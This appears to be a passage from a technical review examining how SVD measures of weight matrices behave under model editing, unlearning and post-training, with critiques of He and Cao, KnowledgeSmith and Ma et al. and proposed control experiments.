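### Nearly equal singular values

Take W = diag(1.01, 1) and add 0.01 in both off-diagonal places:

W′ = [[1.01, 0.01], [0.01, 1]]

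For every input of length one, the output moves by exactly 0.01, about 1% of the output's length. W′ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so its singular vectors are its eigenvectors. The angle formula from the earlier example gives tan 2θ = 0.02/0.01 = 2, so the singular vectors on both sides have turned by about 31.7°. The singular values have changed by less than 1%, to 1.016 and 0.994. Adding the same 0.01 to diag(3, 1) turns the vectors by only 0.29°.

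The reason is the shape of the ellipsoid that W makes out of a sphere. For diag(3, 1) it is a long ellipse, and a small dent hardly moves its long axis. For diag(1.01, 1) it is almost a circle, and a small dent decides which way the long axis points. When two singular values are exactly equal, the axes are arbitrary. Let U₂ and V₂ hold the two pairs of singular vectors that share the value σ. Their part of W is

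σU₂V₂ᵀ = σ(U₂R)(V₂R)ᵀ

for any rotation R, because RRᵀ is the identity. W fixes the plane that the two vectors span on each side, and how one plane maps to the other, but not the vectors themselves. The arbitrary rotation is also the same on both sides, which will matter later.

O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*, give a starker example. Changing diag(1 + ε, 1 − ε) into [[1, ε], [ε, 1]] leaves the singular values the same but turns the singular vectors by 45°, however small ε is.

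Large weight matrices have many singular values that lie close together. Each down-projection matrix in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 singular values. If they were evenly spaced between zero and the largest, each would differ from the next by about 0.06% of the largest. In practice, the largest values are usually further apart, but those in the middle are close enough that a small update can easily mix the singular vectors of neighbouring values.

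### How far an update can turn a subspace

Singular values don't have this problem. Let ‖ΔW‖₂ be the largest singular value of the update, that is, the most it can change the output for an input of length one. Weyl's inequality states that no singular value moves by more than this:

|σᵢ′ − σᵢ| ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂

A small update can therefore rotate the singular vectors through a large angle, but it cannot change any singular value by a large absolute amount. This is a second reason small updates tend to look like rotation.

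For singular vectors, the standard result is the Davis–Kahan theorem. Davis and Kahan proved it for eigenvectors in 1970, and Wedin extended it to singular vectors in 1972. Let θ be the largest principal angle between the spans of the first k singular vectors before and after the update. In the version that O'Rourke and colleagues state,

sin θ ≤ 2‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

The bound on the rotation grows with the size of the update and shrinks as the gap between the last singular value kept and the first one left out widens. For diag(3, 1) with an update of size 0.01, the bound on the sine of the angle is 0.01, so the leading direction can turn by at most 0.57°. For diag(1.01, 1) with the same update, the bound is 2, which places no limit on the rotation because a sine never exceeds 1.

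The bound doesn't depend on the gaps between singular values inside the chosen subspace, so comparing well-separated subspaces is safer than comparing single vectors. Suppose W = diag(3, 1.01, 1) and the update again adds 0.01 between the last two axes. The angle between the leading subspaces is 0° for k = 1, 31.7° for k = 2 and 0° for k = 3, because only k = 2 separates the two nearly equal singular values. It is best to choose k at a clear gap in the original matrix's spectrum before looking at the edited matrix, and to report that gap together with ‖ΔW‖₂. If the spectrum has no clear gap, results for a range of k are more informative than one angle.

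A subspace from the middle of the spectrum needs a gap at both ends. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a bound for this case that uses only the gaps of the original matrix, so a researcher can work it out before making the edit. They also give a version for covariance matrices, which applies to principal components:

sin θ ≤ 2‖S′ − S‖₂ / (smallest gap to a neighbouring variance)

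S and S′ are the two covariance matrices, and θ is the angle by which one component rotates. Using a different sample of prompts also changes S, and that alone can make two components with similar variances swap or mix.

These are worst-case bounds, and typical rotations can be much smaller. O'Rourke and colleagues simulated a 400 × 400 matrix of rank two whose two non-zero singular values were 8 apart, and randomly added +1 or −1 to every entry. This noise has a largest singular value of about 40, so the bound allows any rotation. In nearly all runs, though, the actual rotation was at most about 11.5° (a sine of 0.2). An uninformative bound is a reason to run controls, but it doesn't by itself make a measured rotation meaningless.

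### He and Cao's study of post-training

He and Cao's study shows how hard it can be to interpret a rotation. They examined instruction tuning and reasoning distillation, which trains a model on long worked solutions from a stronger one. Although neither is a form of editing or unlearning, the same measurements apply to both and raise the same questions.

Their main example is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model. They compared it with its instruction-tuned version and its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For reference, they used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pre-training data.

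They found that post-training rescaled the singular values almost uniformly. In the instruction-tuned model, the average ratio of new to old values was between 0.902 and 0.908 for every type of matrix, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0053. In the reasoning model, the averages were between 0.951 and 0.972, except for W_O, the output matrix of attention, where the average was 1.355. The reference model had average ratios from 0.63 to 0.73 and standard deviations of up to 0.17. Instruction tuning had a much weaker effect in larger models. The average ratios for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were within half a percent of 1, so the scaling was uniform mainly because the singular values had hardly changed.

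Let Q_U = UᵀU′ and Q_V = VᵀV′ be the signed overlap matrices for the left and right singular vectors. He and Cao found that the two matrices nearly matched after both instruction tuning and reasoning distillation, but matched much less closely in the comparison with the reference model. They conclude that post-training applies the same rotation to the left and right singular vectors, and that this rotation encodes the core of what the model learned.

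They tested this by altering models. In the first test, they kept the post-trained model's singular vectors but replaced its singular values with the base model's, multiplied by one rounded factor for each type of matrix. As a control, they did the same with the reference model's singular values. In the second test, which they call ablation, they reset the singular vectors on one side of each attention matrix to the base model's and left the other side unchanged. They then tried to repair the damage by applying to the reset side the rotation they had measured on the other side. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH-500), a general knowledge test (MMLU) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA).

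| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 85.1 | 65.5 | 48.0 | 30.4 |
| with scaled base singular values | 85.6 | 61.7 | 49.5 | 26.0 |
| with scaled reference singular values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after restoration | 84.5 | 66.2 | 41.3 | 27.7 |
| Reasoning | 62.9 | 32.7 | 25.0 | 7.0 |
| with scaled base singular values | 69.5 | 41.5 | 35.5 | 9.5 |
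| with scaled reference singular values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after restoration | 61.5 | 30.9 | 29.0 | 6.8 |

The swap left most of the instruction-tuned model's scores nearly unchanged. This fits the claim that instruction tuning mostly scaled the singular values by a common factor, but it is a weak test because the swap changed typical singular values by only around 1%. The reasoning model's scores rose by 2 to 10 points. One likely cause is that fewer of its answers hit the limit of 1,024 tokens after the swap. Its GSM8K answers shrank from 540 tokens to 427. The original model probably ran out of space on many GPQA questions, since it used 952 tokens on average and scored 7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

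The control swap's zeros are hard to interpret because the swap changed both the pattern of the singular values and their overall size. The reference model's singular values are 27% to 37% smaller on average than the base model's, and He and Cao used the same scaling factors for both swaps, so the control weakened every type of matrix by about a third. A control that changed the pattern but matched the base model's overall size would show which change broke the model.

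He and Cao also conclude that post-training only rotates the bases that pre-training formed. For a square matrix, this is true of any update, because the full set of singular vectors always spans the whole space. The near equality of Q_U and Q_V is the more substantial finding.

### Why small updates give matching rotations

That near equality may follow from the updates being small, whatever the model learned. The argument needs only the matrix P = UᵀΔWV from the previous section, whose entries are written eᵢⱼ here. Let W be square, and write the new decomposition as a small change to the old one:

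U′ ≈ U(I + A), V′ ≈ V(I + B), Σ′ ≈ Σ + D

The entry aᵢⱼ is the angle, in radians, by which output direction j tilts towards output direction i, and bᵢⱼ is the same for the input side. Singular vectors have to stay at right angles to one another, so if j tilts towards i, then i must tilt away from j by the same amount. This gives aⱼᵢ = −aᵢⱼ and bⱼᵢ = −bᵢⱼ, with zeros on the diagonals. Now substitute these into W′ = U′Σ′V′ᵀ, multiply by Uᵀ on the left and V on the right, and drop all products of two small terms. What remains is

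P = D + AΣ − ΣB

On the diagonal, each singular value changes by eᵢᵢ. Each pair of different directions i and j gives two equations:

eᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼσⱼ − bᵢⱼσᵢ

eⱼᵢ = bᵢⱼσⱼ − aᵢⱼσᵢ

Adding them gives the part of the turn that the two sides share, and subtracting them gives the part in which they differ:

aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ = (eᵢⱼ + eⱼᵢ)/(σⱼ − σᵢ)

aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ = (eᵢⱼ − eⱼᵢ)/(σᵢ + σⱼ)

Such formulas are easy to get wrong. Okša (2007), in *Correction of Errors in the First-Order Perturbation Expansions of Singular Vectors*, corrected several errors in an earlier published version. The two formulas above agree with the general ones in *Derivative of the truncated singular value and eigen decomposition* (2025). For the small edit of diag(3, 1) from the previous section, where e₁₂ = 0.1 and e₂₁ = 0, they predict turns of 2.15° on the input side and 0.72° on the output side, which match the exact values to two decimal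 places.

The rotation shared by the left and right singular vectors is inversely proportional to the gap between the two singular values, so it becomes very large when they are close. The difference between the left and right rotations is inversely proportional to the sum of the singular values, so a near tie does not make it large. If the entries of P are random and independent, the typical size of this difference relative to the sum of the two rotations is |σᵢ − σⱼ|/(σᵢ + σⱼ), which is about 0.5% for singular values of 1.01 and 1. The relative mismatch can be larger when the singular values are far apart, but the rotations themselves are then small. Most of the visible rotation therefore comes from pairs with close singular values, for which the left and right vectors rotate almost equally.

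When two singular values are close, an edit that links one input direction to one output direction can look like a shared rotation, even though the edit is one-sided. In diag(3, 1), such an edit turned the input side three times as far as the output side. In diag(1.01, 1), an edit of the same form, with e₁₂ = 0.001 and e₂₁ = 0, turns the input side by 2.87° and the output side by 2.84°.

Post-training also multiplied the singular values by a common factor α, which was well below 1 in the smaller Qwen models. Uniform rescaling doesn't change the singular vectors, so the argument applies to the remaining update, W′ − αW. The argument also holds for large rotations. For a square matrix, Q_U equals Q_V exactly when U′V′ᵀ = UVᵀ. UVᵀ is the orthogonal matrix closest to W, and its sensitivity to an update depends on sums of singular values, not on the gaps between them. At the bottom of the spectrum,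 these sums are also close to zero, so Q_U and Q_V can differ there.

Some of He and Cao's own observations fit this explanation. The singular vectors with the largest singular values turned least. He and Cao take this as a sign that fine-tuning mainly acts elsewhere, but wide gaps between the largest singular values would produce the same pattern. They found the match even closer after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had moved those weights less. They also describe post-training as a perturbation of the pre-trained subspaces.

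He and Cao did check that the rotations were not trivially small, by computing ‖Q_U − I‖/n, the distance of Q_U from the identity divided by the number of directions. However, if near ties between singular values are common, even a small update can produce a large rotation. As written, the measure also depends on the arbitrary signs of the singular vectors. A completely random rotation gives about √(2/n), and so does a matrix with no rotation in which the software has flipped half of the signs.

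This argument is algebraic, and as of December 2026 no published review or reply seems to make it or answer it. Its weak point is the assumption that W′ − αW is small enough, which one would have to measure for each matrix. It also doesn't explain why the scaling is nearly uniform or why the factor for W_O is large. The argument implies that a match between the two sides is poor evidence that the rotations contain something the model learned, but it doesn't rule out that they do.

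### Ablation and restoration in the same light

A score of 0% after ablation is not strong evidence that the shared rotation matters, because a model whose weights had hardly changed could also score 0%. In the diag(1.01, 1) example, the left and right singular vectors both turn by 31.7°, and the two turns almost cancel, so W′ differs from W by only 0.01. Resetting one side removes the cancellation and leaves outputs off by about 0.55 of their length, more than fifty times the effect of the update itself. Errors like this in every attention matrix would probably ruin the model's output, whether or not the update had taught the model anything.

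Restoration would then work because the missing rotation is nearly the same as the one on the other side. To first order, it replaces both eᵢⱼ and eⱼᵢ with a weighted average of the two:

(σⱼeᵢⱼ + σᵢeⱼᵢ)/(σᵢ + σⱼ)

For close neighbours, this is nearly the plain average. In the one-way edit above, restoration would turn the single entry of 0.001 into two entries of about 0.0005. The restored matrix therefore differs from the trained one but lies within roughly one update's distance of both the trained matrix and the rescaled original. Restoration also brings back the cancellation, and the model can work again.

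In the restorations shown in the table, He and Cao altered only the attention matrices, so the feed-forward layers kept all their changes from post-training. This makes it hard to tell whether the restored scores depend on what the attention matrices had learned. A simple check would be to put the base model's attention matrices, multiplied by the same factor α, into the post-trained model. If that model scored as well as the restored one, the restoration would be little evidence about the rotation. A more direct test would be to add harmless random noise to the base model, then carry out the same ablation and restoration. The algebra predicts the same collapse and recovery, even though adding noise involves no learning.

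Feed-forward matrices gave less regular results. In the instruction-tuned model, He and Cao recovered a GSM8K score of only 61.5% by restoring one side, compared with 84.5% by restoring the other. In the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B, one of the two feed-forward restorations failed completely. They suggest that errors build up as signals pass through the model, or that one side rotates ahead of the other. The matrices' rectangular shape may also contribute, because on one side the singular vectors can leave the span of the old ones, and a rotation borrowed from the other side cannot reproduce that movement.

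### Controls

The most basic control is a random update of equal size, added to the same matrix and measured in the same way. If it causes as much rotation as the real edit, the result reflects the size of the update and the spacing of the singular values. But updates with the same sum of squared entries can have very different largest singular values. A random matrix with the dimensions of GPT-2 XL's down-projection spreads its squared size over 1,600 directions, so its largest singular value is only about one twenty-seventh that of a rank-one edit with the same sum. A fairer control keeps the singular values of ΔW and gives them random singular vectors. Reporting both controls separates the effect of the edit's rank from the effect of its directions.

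Random updates lack the structure common to all training on text, so a second comparison should come from unrelated fine-tuning. For unlearning, this means training the same layers on other texts with the same optimiser until ‖ΔW‖ is the same. For a single edit, it means using the same editor on other facts. A rotation that also appears after unrelated training is not specific to unlearning.

Repeated runs show how much of a result is due to chance. Each run should start from the same original weights and vary the random seed, the order of the data and, for representations, the sample of prompts. Models trained from scratch with different seeds don't work for this. The blog post *Features of SAEs are universal* compares such models using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break hidden representations into features. An autoencoder trained on one model did worse on another than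 always guessing the mean. After a Procrustes rotation aligned the two models, the fit rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 on Pythia, a family of open language models. That rotation was about as large as a random rotation would be. A model retrained from a new seed without the forget set will therefore look heavily rotated for reasons unrelated to forgetting. Retraining from the same initial weights as the original model reduces this problem, and measures that ignore rotation avoid it.

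Before comparing single vectors, one also has to match their signs and order. Yu and colleagues choose the sign that makes the inner product of the old and new vectors non-negative. In an SVD, uᵢ and vᵢ have to flip together. To match the order, one can pair old and new vectors one to one to maximize the total overlap in the overlap matrix. Matching always makes two decompositions look more alike, so one has to apply it to the random and unrelated updates too. Matching also cannot undo mixing between vectors with close singular values, where only the subspace they span is stable.

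Rounding weights can itself rotate singular vectors. In He and Cao's study, the base and instruction-tuned models came in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and the reasoning models in the more precise 32-bit format. They converted everything to 32 bits before the analysis, which makes the calculations consistent but cannot restore digits lost when the developers saved the models. Rounding to BF16 can change a weight by up to 0.4%, which may be enough to rotate singular vectors whose singular values are close together. It can also distort a small edit. A weight of 0.02 stays the same after rounding if the edit changes it by less than about 0.00006, and a rank-one update usually no longer has rank one after the edited model is saved in BF16. It is therefore safer to compute ΔW before saving, and to measure how far rounding alone rotates the same subspaces.

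## Does editing rotate and unlearning shrink?

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo et al.) compares an editing method with an unlearning method and concludes that editing gently rotates and slightly rescales a model's representation space, while unlearning shrinks some of its dimensions more sharply. This fits the aims of the two methods, since an edit gives a fact a new answer and unlearning is supposed to weaken the fact. But there is little evidence for the conclusion, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the goal, editing or unlearning, from the effect of the algorithm.

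### The experiment

Luo and colleagues used 13 models from six families (Llama 3, Qwen3, QwQ, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek), ranging from 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning. Each run changed one fact in biology, economics, history or physics, such as the year DNA's double helix was discovered, which was changed from 1953 to 1955.

The training questions came from three levels of a knowledge hierarchy. Root questions are about the fact itself, intermediate questions about its role in a field such as genetics, and leaf questions about specific consequences, such as its effect on forensic science. Each run used between 1 and 10,000 different questions about the same fact, so the largest runs don't show what happens when someone changes 10,000 facts. The test on each subject was also small, probably 24 questions, since nearly all its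 scores are multiples of 1/24. A single answer would then change a score by about four percentage points.

ReLearn is an unusual choice to represent unlearning. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, developed it as an alternative to gradient ascent and NPO, which only push down the probability of the old answer. ReLearn teaches a vague replacement. Asked how fans can contact an invented person, the original model gives an email address, and the retrained one should answer that they can use conventional electronic channels. A second language model writes the replacements, along with reworded versions of each question, and checks that they reveal nothing sensitive. The training loss is

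L = E[−log π(ỹ|x)] + E[−log π(y|x)] + E[KL(π‖π_ref)]

The first term covers the replacement answers ỹ and some general text, and the second covers the retain set. The third penalises departures from the original model's predictions on the retain set. All three are ordinary training losses, and none rewards a wrong prediction. After ReLearn, Llama-2-7B-chat no longer gave the target knowledge in 81% of cases on TOFU, and it kept 98% of the other knowledge. With NPO and a retain loss, the figures were 100% and 54%.

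Luo and colleagues made ReLearn even more like editing by putting the updated fact in the retain set, so that their unlearning runs also taught the model a new answer.

### What the similarity scores can show

Luo and colleagues measured changes in representations using CKA and three other metrics, including L2 distance, which grows as the model moves away from the original. The table below shows some of their averages.

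| Normalised score | 1 sample | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, unlearning | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.692 |
| CKA, editing | 0.958 | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| L2 distance, unlearning | 0.013 | 0.286 | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.948 |
| L2 distance, editing | 0.054 | 0.368 | 0.507 | 0.628 | 0.633 |

They interpret these numbers as an abrupt transition under unlearning and a smoother, more local adjustment under editing. In the appendix they place the transition at around 1,000 samples, but the average CKA falls most between 10 and 100 samples and then partly recovers.

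The table doesn't show how much the representations changed, because its CKA scores have been rescaled. For each model, Luo and colleagues took the logarithms of the scores and rescaled them linearly so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. Raw scores of 0.999, 0.995 and 0.990 would become 1, 0.56 and 0, although all three indicate nearly identical representations.

The reported scores may not allow a comparison between editing and unlearning. In the appendix tables for Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen3 and QwQ, every measure reaches exactly 0 and exactly 1 under editing, and does so again under unlearning. If the two methods had been scaled together, each measure would normally reach 0 under only one method and 1 under only one method. Luo and colleagues probably scaled them separately, in which case a score of 0.714 for editing can't be compared with a score of 0.692 for unlearning.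 The averages also hide differences between model families. In Mistral and Gemma, the normalised CKA mostly fell further under editing.

Some of the data also look unreliable. The physics scores for unlearning are identical to three decimal places for QwQ and Mistral. For the two Mistral and two Gemma models, the appendix lists almost the same accuracies, row by row, after editing as after unlearning, and two different methods are unlikely to produce that match by chance. The editing scores for 1,000 and 10,000 samples are identical in nearly every row, so the scores may level off smoothly only because the extra samples had no effect on the edit.

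Even clean CKA values could not support the claim about rotation, because CKA ignores a rotation of the whole space.

### The link to behaviour

Luo and colleagues argue that edits spread too far and alter related facts, while unlearning doesn't spread far enough, and they use the geometry to explain this difference. They asked the models open-ended questions, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and sorted the failures into six types.

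| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Old fact survives | 20% | 35% |
| Change spreads to related facts | 35% | 15% |
| New fact contradicts related ones | 30% | 12% |
| Unrelated knowledge gets worse | 18% | 10% |
| Model follows instructions less well | 22% | 18% |
| Model invents more | 5% | 4% |

The editing column adds up to 130%, so an answer can presumably count under more than one type. According to the paper, a rotation spreads the new association to neighbouring facts, while a local loss of capacity does not affect those facts.

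The multiple-choice evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than it appears, because Luo and colleagues use accuracy on multi-hop questions, which reach the fact through a related one, as a proxy for both kinds of failure. They count one minus this accuracy as editing spreading too far, and the accuracy itself as unlearning not spreading far enough. If an edited model and an unlearned model both answered 25% of these questions correctly, the edited model would score 75% for spreading too far and the unlearned model 25% for not spreading far enough, although they had behaved alike.

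It is also unclear why rotation should spread further than shrinkage. A deletion is the basic rank-one edit with v* = 0, so how far either one spreads depends on how similar the keys are and how long the residual is, whether or not the singular vectors rotate. Luo and colleagues don't report whether models with more rotation also show more spreading, which would test the proposed link.

Some of their other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that editing is gentle. After 100 editing samples, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's MMLU accuracy fell from about 59% to between 23% and 27% for every subject and level. Guessing gives 25%. After 100 unlearning samples, it stayed near 59%. But when they changed five facts one after another, unlearning did more damage. Accuracy on the first edited fact fell from 55.0% to 53.5%, while accuracy on the first unlearned fact fell from 54.2% to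 27.2%. Which method does more damage therefore depends on the model and the test, and a single geometric label for each method can't explain both results.

### The singular value analysis

Luo and colleagues compare the SVD of weight matrices before and after editing or unlearning. They describe moderate changes in singular values after editing, with the old and new singular vectors closely aligned across layers. They describe a sharper drop in singular values and a less stable alignment after unlearning.

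Less stable alignment means more rotation. Taken at face value, the description therefore implies that unlearning changed both the strengths and the directions more than editing did. This differs from the conclusion that editing rotates and unlearning shrinks.

Even in the appendices, Luo and colleagues don't say which models, layers or types of matrix they decomposed, how many singular vectors they compared or how large the changes were. They do report tests there of two more methods, gradient ascent and an editor called MEND, which trains a small network to turn gradients into edits. They concluded that the pattern across the three levels doesn't depend on the algorithm, but for these two methods they measured only accuracy, not singular values.

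The unreported choice of layers matters a great deal because AlphaEdit, like MEMIT, changes only the down-projection matrices of a few layers picked in advance. In every other matrix ΔW is zero, so the singular vectors match perfectly. If an editor changes five layers out of 32, a plot across all layers will show perfect alignment in 27 of them, however large the edit was in the other five. Luo and colleagues also report that leaf-level changes concentrate in later layers while root-level changes spread through the network. For AlphaEdit, that can't be true of the weights outside the chosen layers, because those weights don't change.

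Xu and colleagues trained ReLearn with LoRA, which usually adds a low-rank update to matrices in every layer. LoRA can create intruder dimensions even when the training does not involve unlearning. If Luo and colleagues kept this setting, LoRA alone might account for the less stable alignment after unlearning.

LoRA also limits how much shrinkage is possible. Suppose ΔW has rank r, and let B be the best approximation of W′ with rank i − 1. The distance between W′ and B, measured by the largest singular value of their difference, is σᵢ′. Since W − (B − ΔW) = W′ − B, the matrix B − ΔW lies equally close to W, and its rank is at most i − 1 + r. No matrix of that rank can be closer to W than σᵢ₊ᵣ, so

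σᵢ′ ≥ σᵢ₊ᵣ

After a LoRA update of rank r = 8, the hundredth singular value can't be smaller than the old 108th. In a matrix with 4,096 evenly spaced singular values, each one except the last eight could fall by at most about 0.2% of the largest. Large drops are possible at the top of the spectrum, where the gaps are wide. But if the plots show strong shrinkage throughout the spectrum, a single low-rank LoRA update can't have caused it.

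Luo and colleagues also don't report matching the size of the update, ‖ΔW‖, between the methods, and a small enough update looks like nearly pure rotation whatever its purpose. He and Cao found shrinkage after ordinary instruction tuning, so it isn't specific to unlearning. The comparison needed the random and unrelated updates described earlier as controls.

Lastly, all of this concerns weights, while the conclusion concerns representation space, and a change in one need not appear in the other.

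### Editing algorithms with an unlearning goal

Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the goals of editing and unlearning. They treat the two as the same optimisation problem with different target answers. In their experiment, however, both methods used a new answer as the target, and the algorithms differed in almost every other way. One computed a projected update for a few matrices, and the other trained the model by gradient descent. Any real difference in geometry is therefore at least as likely to come from the algorithm as from the goal.

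Research that uses editing algorithms for unlearning offers a better way to separate the two. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, treats editors as standard baselines for unlearning. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its own refusals and uses them as the new answers. It finds that AlphaEdit and WISE are strong baselines among the editors it tests, especially for knowledge from pre-training. So an editing algorithm, which supposedly rotates, can also work for unlearning.

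In ROME's formula for a single edit, the goal affects the update only through the new output v*. Changing the target from "Paris" to "I don't know" changes the update's output direction and size, but not its rank or input direction. The same holds for MEMIT and AlphaEdit in the first layer they change, where the goal affects only the residuals R. In later layers the keys can differ too, because the methods recompute them after each step.

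The output for a neutral answer, such as "I don't know", also has a direction. In the earlier hand-worked edit of diag(3, 1), the new output was (1, 1). If the output for "I don't know" were (−1, 1), the singular values after the edit would be the same, and the singular vectors would turn by the same angles in the opposite direction. We could not tell from these measures which of the two edits was meant as unlearning.

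In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) use an additive update of this kind to remove everything a model knows about a person or thing. For Jackie Chan, for example, they turn facts about him from the database Wikidata into prompts and add paraphrases. They then decompose the matrix of keys and keep the keys that lie mostly along its leading singular vectors, until these cover a set share of the total, such as 95%. They use SVD to choose the facts, not to measure the result.

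For each remaining prompt j, Han and colleagues look for a shift δⱼ of the hidden representation hⱼ that makes the model answer "Unknown". They penalize the squared distance between hⱼ + δⱼ and the average of the shifted representations found so far, because shifts found separately for each prompt could conflict and leave some facts in place. They then compute the weight update with the MEMIT formula, using the selected keys as the new keys and residuals derived from the shifts.

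The formula doesn't make any singular value of W shrink, but the penalty pulls the representations of different facts about Jackie Chan toward one point, so their variance should fall. The intervention could therefore look like an ordinary edit in the weights and like shrinkage in the representations.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, also start from editing, but their algorithm does remove output directions from the weights. Let the columns of M_f be the old outputs of a layer for the forget-set keys. Lin and colleagues decompose M_fᵀ = UΣVᵀ, so that the columns of V span those outputs, and form the projection

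P = I − VVᵀ

which deletes any part of a vector within that span. The new matrix has the form W′ = PDW. They choose D so that W′ sends the forget-set keys close to a neutral output, for example that of the token that ends a text. D also has to keep W′ close to W on keys from 100,000 sampled encyclopedia entries, and a further penalty keeps DW close to W. The solution has a closed form, so the method needs no training loop.

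Because M_fᵀP = 0, the layer's output can no longer contain any part of the old outputs, whatever the input. If the forget set has r independent old outputs and W has no more rows than columns, at least r singular values of W′ are exactly zero. Unlearning a handful of facts removes only a handful of the layer's thousands of output directions, and Lin and colleagues offer a gradient-descent version for larger forget sets. However, attention and the other layers can still add the deleted directions to the hidden representation.

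This shrinkage would appear for any target. Take W = diag(3, 1) and k = (0, 1) again, with (1, 1) as the new output. The old output is (0, 1), so P keeps only the first coordinate. Leaving out the penalty on DW, the best solution is

W′ = [[3, 1], [0, 0]]

with singular values of 3.16 and 0. The basic edit had the same key and the same target, and left singular values of 3.18 and 0.94. The first algorithm removes a direction and the second keeps both, even though the goal is identical. With "Paris" as its target, ZeroUnlearn would be an editor that shrinks.

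### An experiment to separate goal from algorithm

The comparison that is missing would combine each goal with each algorithm, on the same facts and in the same down-projection matrices.

| Goal | Closed-form update, such as AlphaEdit | Gradient training of the same matrices |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact | Ordinary edit | Fine-tuning on the new answer |
| "I don't know" | Edit with a refusal as its target | ReLearn-style training |
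| Suppression without a replacement | Edit with v* = 0 | NPO |

If unlearning itself causes shrinkage, singular values should fall more in the last two rows than in the first, in both columns. If the algorithm causes it, the columns should differ, but the rows within each column should be similar. If only suppression causes it, singular values should shrink only in the last row, and refusals should resemble new facts. A design with one editor and one unlearning method can't distinguish these possibilities.

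The gradient runs should first train the full matrices, because LoRA would also limit the rank of the updates. A third column could then report LoRA runs. A fourth could report ZeroUnlearn's projection, to show how much shrinkage an algorithm can force when the goal is to teach a new fact.

Matching the updates is harder because two methods that change the answers equally well may need updates of very different sizes (‖ΔW‖). It would be best to run each method at several strengths and plot rotation and rescaling against both ‖ΔW‖ and the share of answers changed. A difference between methods that appears in both plots is unlikely to be a by-product of update size.

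The experiment also needs many facts. Whether a deletion looks like rotation or shrinkage depends on where its key lies among the singular vectors of W, so one fact per subject could give either answer by chance. A researcher who tested each of a few hundred facts in every cell of the table could compare the cells fact by fact and cancel out the effect of the key's position. The singular value ratios, the diagonal share of P and the principal angles on each side should be averaged over the changed matrices only.

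## Measuring the damage from repeated edits

Facts keep changing, so anyone who maintained a model by editing would have to edit it hundreds or thousands of times. Most editing methods that change weights eventually ruin a model edited this way. The model loses facts that earlier edits added and begins to fail at tasks unrelated to the edits. Researchers have used SVD to track this decline and look for its cause.

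To track a model through repeated edits, a researcher can save the weights at regular checkpoints and compare each matrix Wₜ with both the original W₀ and the previous checkpoint. The first comparison measures the accumulated change, and the second measures the size of the latest updates. Both are needed because updates of constant size that pile up in one direction can produce the same accumulated change as updates that grow.

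The number of facts per update also matters. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) edited one fact at a time, and LLaMA-2 7B scored close to zero on general tasks after 100 MEMIT edits. The REVIVE study (Zhang and colleagues) changed 100 facts per update, and LLaMA3-8B stayed stable for about ten updates, or 1,000 facts. The studies also used different models and data, but a total such as "1,000 edits" is hard to interpret without the batch size.

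### The condition number

Ma and colleagues edited LLaMA-2 7B with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, using CounterFact, a benchmark of edits that replace true facts with false ones. With all three editors, the condition number of the edited matrix rose rapidly as edits accumulated, because the largest singular value kept growing while the smallest hardly changed.

To explain why this might matter, they ask how far a key would have to move to produce its old output after an update. For a square, invertible W, the answer takes only a few steps. Suppose Wk = v, let W̃ = W + ΔW, and let k̃ be the key for which W̃k̃ = v. Then

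W̃(k̃ − k) = Wk − W̃k = −ΔW k

and therefore

‖k̃ − k‖/‖k‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂/σ̃_min

where σ̃_min is the smallest singular value of the edited matrix. Ma and colleagues prove a longer version that also covers rectangular matrices. They write the bound in terms of a condition number κ̂, which in the square case is σ_max/σ̃_min:

‖k̃ − k‖/‖k‖ ≤ κ̂ ‖ΔW‖₂/σ_max

They conclude from this that a higher condition number lets the next edit do more damage, so the 201st edit probably disturbs the model much more than the first.

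However, σ_max cancels in the last formula and in every term of the longer version. For an update of fixed size, only the smallest singular value affects the bound, and it hardly changed. For example, diag(3, 1) and diag(300, 1) have condition numbers of 3 and 300. After an update of size 0.1, the smallest singular value of either matrix is still at least 0.9, so the key has to move by at most about 11%.

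The bound also applies less widely than it seems to, because replacing κ̂ with the condition number of the unedited matrix requires the relevant part of the update to be smaller than σ_min. Ma and colleagues checked only that their updates were much smaller than ‖W‖, the largest singular value. In addition, nothing in an edited model moves the key to compensate for the update. If the edit changes only this layer, the key stays the same and the output shifts by ΔW k, which doesn't depend on W. The condition number is therefore better read as a sign that the largest singular value has grown than as the reason the model fails.

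The accumulated update is more informative. The table gives its largest singular value.

| Editor | After 10 edits | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |

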